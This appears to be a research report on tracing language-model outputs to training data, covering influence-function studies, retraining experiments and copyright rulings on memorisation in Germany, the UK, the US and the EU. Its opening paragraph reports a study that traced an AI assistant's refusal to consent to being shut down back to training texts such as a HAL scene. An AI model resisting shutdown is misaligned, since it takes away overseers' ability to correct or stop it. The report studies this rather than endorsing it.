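Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the method practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Previously, the largest models studied this way were image models with 300 million. In one test, they traced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter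 model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal doesn't want its crew to leave, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that many texts contributed to a typical output, so the output was unlikely to come from memorising a handful of them. Surprisingly, though, a text's influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. This implies that a text that names Elspeth Rowe before her lighthouse would have very little influence when a model is given the lighthouse and has to name its keeper.

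*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations, and the models wrote out their working. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

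| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. To check whether the answers to the reasoning questions were simply missing from the 5 million documents, they searched part of the collection directly. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents had not ranked among the 500 most influential.

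The documents that ranked highly often explained a method. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers in the questions differed. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

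The pattern fits a general procedure much better than retrieval of stored solutions, where one would expect a different set of documents to matter for each question. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the output.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so documents with the complete solutions might have been left out. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for sums with such small numbers, and I(x) did pick out relevant methods. A more important limitation for the sceptic's claim is that they calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed, as Grosse and colleagues had done. The study therefore can't show what training data contributed through the attention heads' own weights.

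In the larger model, the few most influential documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. One would expect the opposite if reasoning drew on a broader range of documents, but the difference may be noise.

### Do the scores find the right text?

Ruis and colleagues assumed that a high score identifies relevant data. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026, using small models whose training data they controlled.

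The researchers trained one model with all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and another with those sentences removed. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right. They then ranked 5 million sentences, plus the removed ones in the tests of facts, by their influence on the first model. If influence functions work, the removed sentences should rank highest.

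To isolate a pattern, they took each training sentence's influence on the test sentence and subtracted its influence on a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself". They compared three ways of handling the Hessian. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. The table shows how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the best of these methods contained the pattern or fact. The models were trained on about 5 billion tokens.

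| Removed pattern or fact | Share of the top ten | Best method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" (*There are few cars*) | up to 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "Which" questions (*Which girls ran?*) | up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives (*The boy hurt himself*) | up to 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
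| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | up to 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

GradSim, which omits the Hessian, was consistently the weakest method, so including the Hessian is worthwhile. BM25 presumably found every reflexive because the right and wrong versions differ only in the words "himself" and "herself". The same subtraction partly explains its poor result on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 did much better on facts without the subtraction.

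Many of the high-ranking sentences without the pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The misses on facts are harder to explain this way. On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. The share in the table somewhat understates how much of the removed text ranked highly, because Sindlinger and colleagues also removed many sentences with only one of the names but didn't count them as hits.

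Removing the relevant sentences from the training data also had little effect on factual accuracy. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5% right, and the model trained without those sentences still got 17.3% right. Accuracy on words like "anymore" fell much more, from 86% to 54%. A model can apparently get many facts right without training on any sentence that states them, perhaps by guessing a likely answer or inferring it from related facts. If so, such an answer has no single source to find in the training data.

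Someone who traces a real output usually has no wrong version of it to subtract. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the scores were not good enough without subtracting one. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once. The largest was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, so the results may differ for large models.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more specific reason why the scores fail. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question,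 TRAK found almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names.

The problem lies in the gradient. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where L is the usual loss and L_odds is the negative logarithm of p/(1 − p), the token's odds. Both gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1. The better a model has learned the crucial word in a document, the less that word counts in the document's score. The same factor made repeated passages fade from the dual form.

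Yu and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the odds and scored each document only by its highest-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over all of them. In one case, switching to the odds alone moved the true source from 582nd to first among 1,000 documents. Together, the two changes raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Even a correct ranking may not predict what removing the documents would do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples that taught four models to admit when a question has no reliable answer. They retrained the models after either deleting the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples or counting them twice. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. But rewriting the answers in those examples changed the models' behaviour more than rewriting the answers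 in random ones, so the scores had identified examples that mattered in some way.

Ruis and colleagues had more success with a similar check. Removing highly influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's later training lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones did. So the evidence is mixed, and the choice of method can determine which document ranks as most influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

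### Retraining without the examples

Retraining avoids these approximations. Testing every example separately would take too many training runs, so researchers use a method that needs less computation to choose a group of examples. They then retrain the model without that group, keeping all other settings the same, and compare its outputs with the original model's.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested several attribution methods on a small model trained on 2 million tokens of old books. They took four sentences the model had written and removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples that each method ranked highest. Then they retrained the model and measured how much less probable the sentences had become.

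Removing the samples chosen by BM25 did less damage than removing those chosen by the paper's own method. That method briefly trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then picks the training samples whose loss differs most between the two copies. The result suggests that the samples with the most similar wording weren't always the ones the sentences depended on, at least for literary style, but four sentences are too few to show how general this is.

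Retraining without some examples shows whether the model needed them, given the rest of the training data. A negative result doesn't mean the examples had no effect in the original training, because other examples may have taken their place during retraining. Chen and colleagues show this in their work on induction heads.

To trace a component of the model instead of an output, they replaced the output's log-probability in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head performs induction, and included only that head's own weights. Many of the top-ranked samples were repetitive LaTeX or XML code, and one was just the string "Aczg" over and over. When these samples were left out of training, the heads still formed, but later. Showing the samples to the model twice made the heads form sooner.

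Further experiments found that induction heads do not depend on a small set of documents, although the top tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The influential samples were spread evenly over the training period, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. Samples from an earlier or later period worked as replacements. When the researchers excluded a random 95% of the training samples during the critical period, the heads still developed.

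Chen and colleagues therefore call the heads a "collective property" of the training data. Repetitive text speeds up the heads' development, but no particular document is necessary. The repetition evidently matters much more than the content, because artificial text also raised the heads' scores, by about 10–16%. A language model produced this text by extracting the patterns from the top samples and writing programs to generate more text like them.

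This also fits what Grosse and colleagues had expected, that influence functions would miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. In these experiments, the scores correctly predicted which samples would make the heads form faster or slower, but not that the heads would form anyway.

### A recited sentence and a solved sum

The three methods give very different results for recited text and for a computed answer. Suppose the passage about the Corran Head light appears in the training data three times: in the original local history, on a tourist website that quotes it exactly, and in a newspaper article that paraphrases it. The model recites the sentence about Elspeth Rowe but writes "schoolteacher" for "schoolmaster". It also solves (7 − 4) × 7, a problem from the study by Ruis and colleagues, by writing 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21.

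A text search would find two long matches for the recited sentence, one on each side of "schoolteacher". Both would appear in the local history and on the website, but not in the newspaper article. The details are so specific that a coincidence is practically impossible, though the search can't show which of the two copies the model learned from. The sum "3 × 7 = 21" probably occurs on thousands of pages of schoolwork, and finding it there wouldn't show how the model got the answer.

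The recited sentence is surprisingly hard to trace with influence functions. In the earlier example, the model gave "teacher" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 49 tokens 0.98. The factor 1 − p is therefore 0.5 for "teacher" and 0.02 for each of the others, or 0.98 for all 49 together. If the gradients of the odds are equally large, "teacher" alone makes up about a third of the total (0.5 out of 1.48). The local history counts against the output on that token, because it has "schoolmaster" instead. Its other tokens barely change the weights during training, since the model already predicts them well. A document about some other schoolteacher could easily rank higher than the local history. The correction by Yu and colleagues should help, because it gives the name and the number as much weight as "teacher".

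For the sum, the results of Ruis and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked documents would mostly contain step-by-step arithmetic with other numbers. Documents that state 7 − 4 = 3 might be in the training data but would probably rank lower, and no document would stand out as the source.

Removing only the local history and retraining would probably change little, because the website has the same text. If the model were retrained without either copy, it should lose the wording. The study that added new passages to Pythia made much the same comparison. The retrained model might still learn the keeper's name and the number of strokes from the newspaper article, so it could state the facts without being able to recite the sentence.

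Removing every document that contains (7 − 4) × 7 from the training data would almost certainly leave the model's answer at 21, since it could learn both steps from other documents. Removing every statement that 3 × 7 is 21 might have more effect, if the model had memorised that product instead of calculating it. The answer would then depend on a stored fact, but the model could have learned that fact from any of thousands of documents.

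## When an output can be called derived from a particular work

The sentence about Elspeth Rowe and the answer to (7 − 4) × 7 both depend on training data, but most people would say only the sentence is derived from a particular work. "Derived from" has at least four senses, and people who disagree about an output are often using different senses.

- *Reproduction:* the output contains the work's own words, or something recognisably close to them.
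- *Dependence:* the model would have produced something else if the work had been missing from its training data.
- *Main source:* the model used a fact, phrase or method that it learned mainly from this work.
- *Legal copying:* a court would treat the output, or the model itself, as a copy or adaptation of the work.

### Which test bears on which sense

Comparing an output with a work shows whether the output reproduces it, and doesn't require the model's weights or training data. Showing that the words came from the weights also requires ruling out the prompt, a search tool and chance.

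Dependence calls for counterfactual retraining. One way to express the result is

$$D=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{output}\mid\text{trained with the work})}{P(\text{output}\mid\text{trained without it})}$$

In the Corran Head example, the model had a 0.15 chance of giving the exact continuation, and a model that had never trained on the passage might have a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, so D is about 49. For the sum and any one arithmetic worksheet, D would be close to zero, but probably not exactly zero, because every training example changes the weights a little. Nearly every output therefore depends at least slightly on nearly every work, and a claim of dependence is of little use unless it gives the size of D. "The work" also has to include every copy and quotation of it, such as the one on the website.

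Finding an output's main source takes two steps. First, an intervention can show that the model used a particular piece of information. Then retraining or an influence function can suggest where the model learned it, though influence scores sometimes pick out the wrong documents. Suppose the model writes that the first keeper at Corran Head was a woman called Rowe. If the local history is the only training document that names her, that book is the main source, even though the output repeats none of its sentences.

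No technical test can establish legal copying. Copyright protects the way a work expresses something but leaves facts, ideas and methods free to use, so a court has to decide whether the output takes enough of the protected expression and whether an exception allows it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore look for copyright harm in the outputs and consider how much protection each kind of work has.

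The four senses give different answers in quite ordinary cases.

| Case | Reproduction | Dependence | Main source | Legal copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites a long passage from the local history, still in copyright | Yes | Yes, counting every copy | Yes | Probably |
| It gives the keeper's name in its own words | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| It recites a chapter of a novel whose copyright has expired | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
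| A chatbot copies a news article that its search tool has just fetched | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| The model solves (7 − 4) × 7 after training on a school workbook | No | Hardly | No | No |

An answer does not always depend on its main source. If an unrelated parish newsletter also names the keeper, the answer may not depend on the local history, even if the model learned it mainly from there.

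### Two judgments in Munich

Courts have considered these questions mostly in copyright cases. One chamber of the Munich Regional Court has issued two detailed rulings on memorisation, both in cases brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music.

The first case concerned the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and ChatGPT had returned the lyrics exactly or with small changes. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that the models reproducibly contained the lyrics. It inferred this by comparing the lyrics with the outputs, without needing to know which data OpenAI had used for training.

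OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store specific training data, and that users are responsible for what they make the chatbot write. CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics when prompted. Versions with invented lines also counted, as long as the original remained recognisable. The ruling left open how memorisation works and whether attention was responsible.

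By the standards of extraction research, the chatbot's outputs are good evidence that the model's weights encode the lyrics, because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole chorus from a song's title. This assumes the chatbot wasn't searching the web, which still needs to be checked.

The second case, against the music generator Suno, was harder because GEMA claimed only the music, not the lyrics. Conventus Law describes the judgment of 31 July 2026. Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on all six compositions, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA gave the system each song's lyrics, title and a style tag, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the system produced recognisably similar music. The court reasoned that lyrics constrain where the stresses fall but not the shape of the tune, so the tune must have come from the model.

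GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The court did not regard this as steering the model, since repeating a prompt changes neither the input nor the probabilities. That is right, but repetition makes a coincidental match more likely. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a similar tune independently, the chance of at least one match in 176 attempts would be about 1 in 5,700. If the chance per attempt were one in a thousand, it would be about 16%. Pop songs share many conventions, so the true chance isn't obvious. One could estimate it by entering the lyrics of songs released after the model's training and counting how often the output resembled the real tune. The judges compared the works note by note themselves. They refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the resemblance.

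Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only six works, and the court's argument is the better one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that copyright concerns specific works, so a model's average memorisation is a poor guide to how much it memorised of any one work. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised very little of the average book but nearly all of one Harry Potter novel.

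The judges compared the model's storage with a JPEG image that loads progressively, where the information is scattered through the file, and with an MP3, which discards detail that listeners won't miss. The comparison works for scattered and lossy storage, but less well for how the stored information is used. Each MP3 file plays one recording, whereas a model uses many of the same weights to recite a text and to write a new one.

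An exception in European copyright law lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rightsholder has opted out. In both cases, the court held that this exception can cover the copies needed to assemble a training corpus, but not the works that end up in the model. In the Suno case, it added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

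Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and its appeal was still pending when the court ruled against Suno, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Suno can also appeal.

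### The opposite answer in London

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had sued over the use of its pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, by the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs. That left a narrower claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" which Stability AI had imported or dealt in.

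The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected it. In a passage that IRIS Merlin quotes, she wrote that the weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one, and that they are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned during training.

The UK ruling conflicts with the Munich ruling less than it appears to. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the two courts had very different evidence about whether prompts could make the models output their training works, and that the two countries define reproduction differently. GEMA could point to specific songs in specific outputs. We can infer little about a model that has recited a named work from the finding that Stable Diffusion stores none of Getty's pictures. However, the UK judge's contrast between learned patterns and stored works is less convincing as a general principle, since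 a model also memorises a text by learning.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that something can be an "infringing copy" in law even if nobody made an actual copy. If the appeal judges agree, a model could count as an infringing copy without any evidence that it had memorised a picture, and the legal sense of "derived" would no longer depend on reproduction at all.

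### Training and outputs in American cases

When Lemley and Cooper reviewed the law in 2026, more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending, but US courts had not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of a work it has memorised. Courts have, however, rejected the idea that an output is derived from a work just because it depends on that work.

Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* dismissed claims that a model is a derivative work, the American term for an adaptation, simply because the developer trained it on the plaintiffs' works. The judge in *Kadrey* said this would mean that Meta's LLaMA model and a book by the comedian Sarah Silverman were similar when put side by side. *The rare bug is an existential threat*, a blog post on AI copyright, quotes him as adding, "That makes my head explode when I try to understand that." In *Tremblay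 v. OpenAI* (2024), another judge dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the books in its training data.

Claims about particular outputs have fared better. In 2025, a court in New York let the *New York Times* and a group of authors proceed with claims that outputs of OpenAI's models were substantially similar to their works. The ruling doesn't mean that they will win.

Most of the American litigation concerns an earlier step, the copies developers make to train their models. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". In 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. The Munich court, which applied American law to Suno's training in the United States,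 rejected fair use. It distinguished the Californian cases because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. It held that songs memorised in the weights are reproductions under German law, but did not decide whether they are under American law.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows that a developer can lose a copyright case over the copies it made for training, even if the outputs reproduce nothing. Ross, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on memos that used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. In 2025, a district court found that this wasn't fair use, mainly because Ross was building a competing product. On appeal, the Third Circuit had to consider whether fair use protects such copying when the system "produced only non-infringing outputs", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*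 words the question. The court ruled against Ross in 2026. It explicitly said that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in those cases almost immediately.

### When the article is in the prompt

The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) depends on the distinction drawn at the start of this report between text in the prompt and information in the weights. The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's answers. It said Google had trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them.

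The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. Training also isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. Fetching articles in real time to answer a user's question is an online use, and he thinks it can infringe that right in some circumstances.

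Gemini could therefore have repeated an article that its search tool had put in the prompt, without having memorised any of it. For this right, the relevant route from the article to the output is the prompt, and evidence that the weights hold the article would be irrelevant.

Szpunar (2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*) also argues that training involves copying the works, although he describes some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court.

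### Is a model that can recite a work a copy of it?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. They count a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any method, not only ordinary prompting. On this view, the copying happens in training, and a recitation only reveals it. They also stress that not all learning is memorisation, so a model isn't a copy of everything it has trained on.

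The wording of the American statute gives them some support. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Weights on a disk fit this definition if the software can reproduce the book from them. The statute doesn't address an object that reproduces the book only some of the time.

Critics object to calling the numbers in a network a copy. Andres Guadamuz, a law scholar at the University of Sussex, argues in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026) that a model contains no copies as such. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, accuses the Munich court of treating latent statistical representations as if they were fixed copies. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* complains that lawyers talk about training as a single act. The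 collected texts on the developer's disks are clearly copies, the training loop mostly makes temporary copies in memory, and the finished model is a separate question.

These critics, like the developers, are right that nobody can open the weights and read a lyric in them, and a model does draw on its general knowledge of language even when it recites. But a pattern specific enough to bring back one particular text is a way of storing that text, so learning "only patterns" doesn't rule out storing a work. The two-by-two matrix in the earlier example held both capitals in the same four numbers and still returned Paris for France. The researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls that he and his colleagues extracted about 600 training examples from GPT-2 after giving it nothing meaningful as input, and he explains that the text had to come from somewhere in the model.

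The remaining dispute is over how easy the text must be to extract. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of the leading cases, though he had no clients at the time of writing.

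Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would presumably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but not of a passage that takes 10²¹ attempts to extract. *Beloved* is harder to classify, since most of it comes out only if the user first supplies long stretches of the novel. A functional rule could also make a model's status depend on things outside its weights, because a better prompting method might make an unchanged model count as a copy.

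The Munich court has so far taken a different view of the model, but ease of extraction affected another part of its Suno judgment. It held that the right of reproduction doesn't require the system to output a work repeatedly. But it rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because someone who may need 176 attempts to get a song can't get it at a time of their choosing.

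### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Copyright cases usually start from a published work that anyone can compare with the output. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem concerns unpublished ideas, so outsiders have much less evidence to examine. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

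Live Science reported the argument over credit in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also entered prompts into OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says the prompts could not have influenced its model.

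The method could have reached the agents by two routes, and each would leave different evidence.

- *Through the weights.* OpenAI would have had to train the model on Buckmaster's prompts or on text based on them. The relevant records are the training data, their dates, and copies of the model saved before the prompts existed.
- *Through the agents' own prompts.* Somebody who had heard of the method could have suggested it in the instructions, or an agent could have found a description of it. The relevant records are the instructions and the agents' complete logs. Inspecting the weights would reveal nothing.

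The agents may instead have arrived at the method from the published literature, as Buckmaster and Alpöge may have done. Only OpenAI has the records that could distinguish these explanations. If its training data ended before the first of the prompts, that would rule out the first route but not the second. If an older version of the model were run on the problem and found the same proof, that would show the prompts weren't necessary, though they might still have contributed the first time.

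Comparing the proofs is the only test open to everyone, but it can't show whether one group's work was derived from the other's, because two groups can reach the same method independently. The proofs are also of different theorems. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

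Copyright law would be of little help even with all the records, since it doesn't protect mathematical methods. Mathematicians give credit for ideas and for having them first, so they care whether a proof depends on earlier work and which work was its main source. A proof could take all its ideas from an earlier manuscript without sharing a sentence with it.

### How much the mechanism matters

The mechanism doesn't matter when judging whether an output reproduces a work. The Corran Head sentence is the same whether an attention head supplied the keeper's name, a feed-forward layer did, or the user pasted it into the prompt. The mechanism matters almost as little for dependence, because retraining compares the outputs of two models and requires no knowledge of their internals.

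Whether the model recalled or computed an answer matters most for finding the answer's main source, because the two kinds of answer trace back to different training documents. It matters much less which component recalled it. If the model recalled "Elspeth" from the local history, that book is the source, whichever layer stored the name.

The Gemini case shows that it matters in law whether the words came through the prompt or from the weights. In disputes over whether a model is itself a copy, the relevant issue is whether the work can be recovered from the weights. No ruling described here depends on whether attention retrieved the text. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń takes the broader question to be whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive directly counts as reproduction. That question is the same for every kind of layer.

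Which layers store a text matters when someone has to carry out a judgment. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model as well as in its outputs. A filter could keep them out of ChatGPT's answers without changing any weights. Removing them from the model without retraining it is much harder, because edits that stop a recitation often leave text that slightly different prompts can recover. To do this, an engineer would need to know which weights hold the lyrics, in attention or elsewhere, and what else the model uses those weights for.
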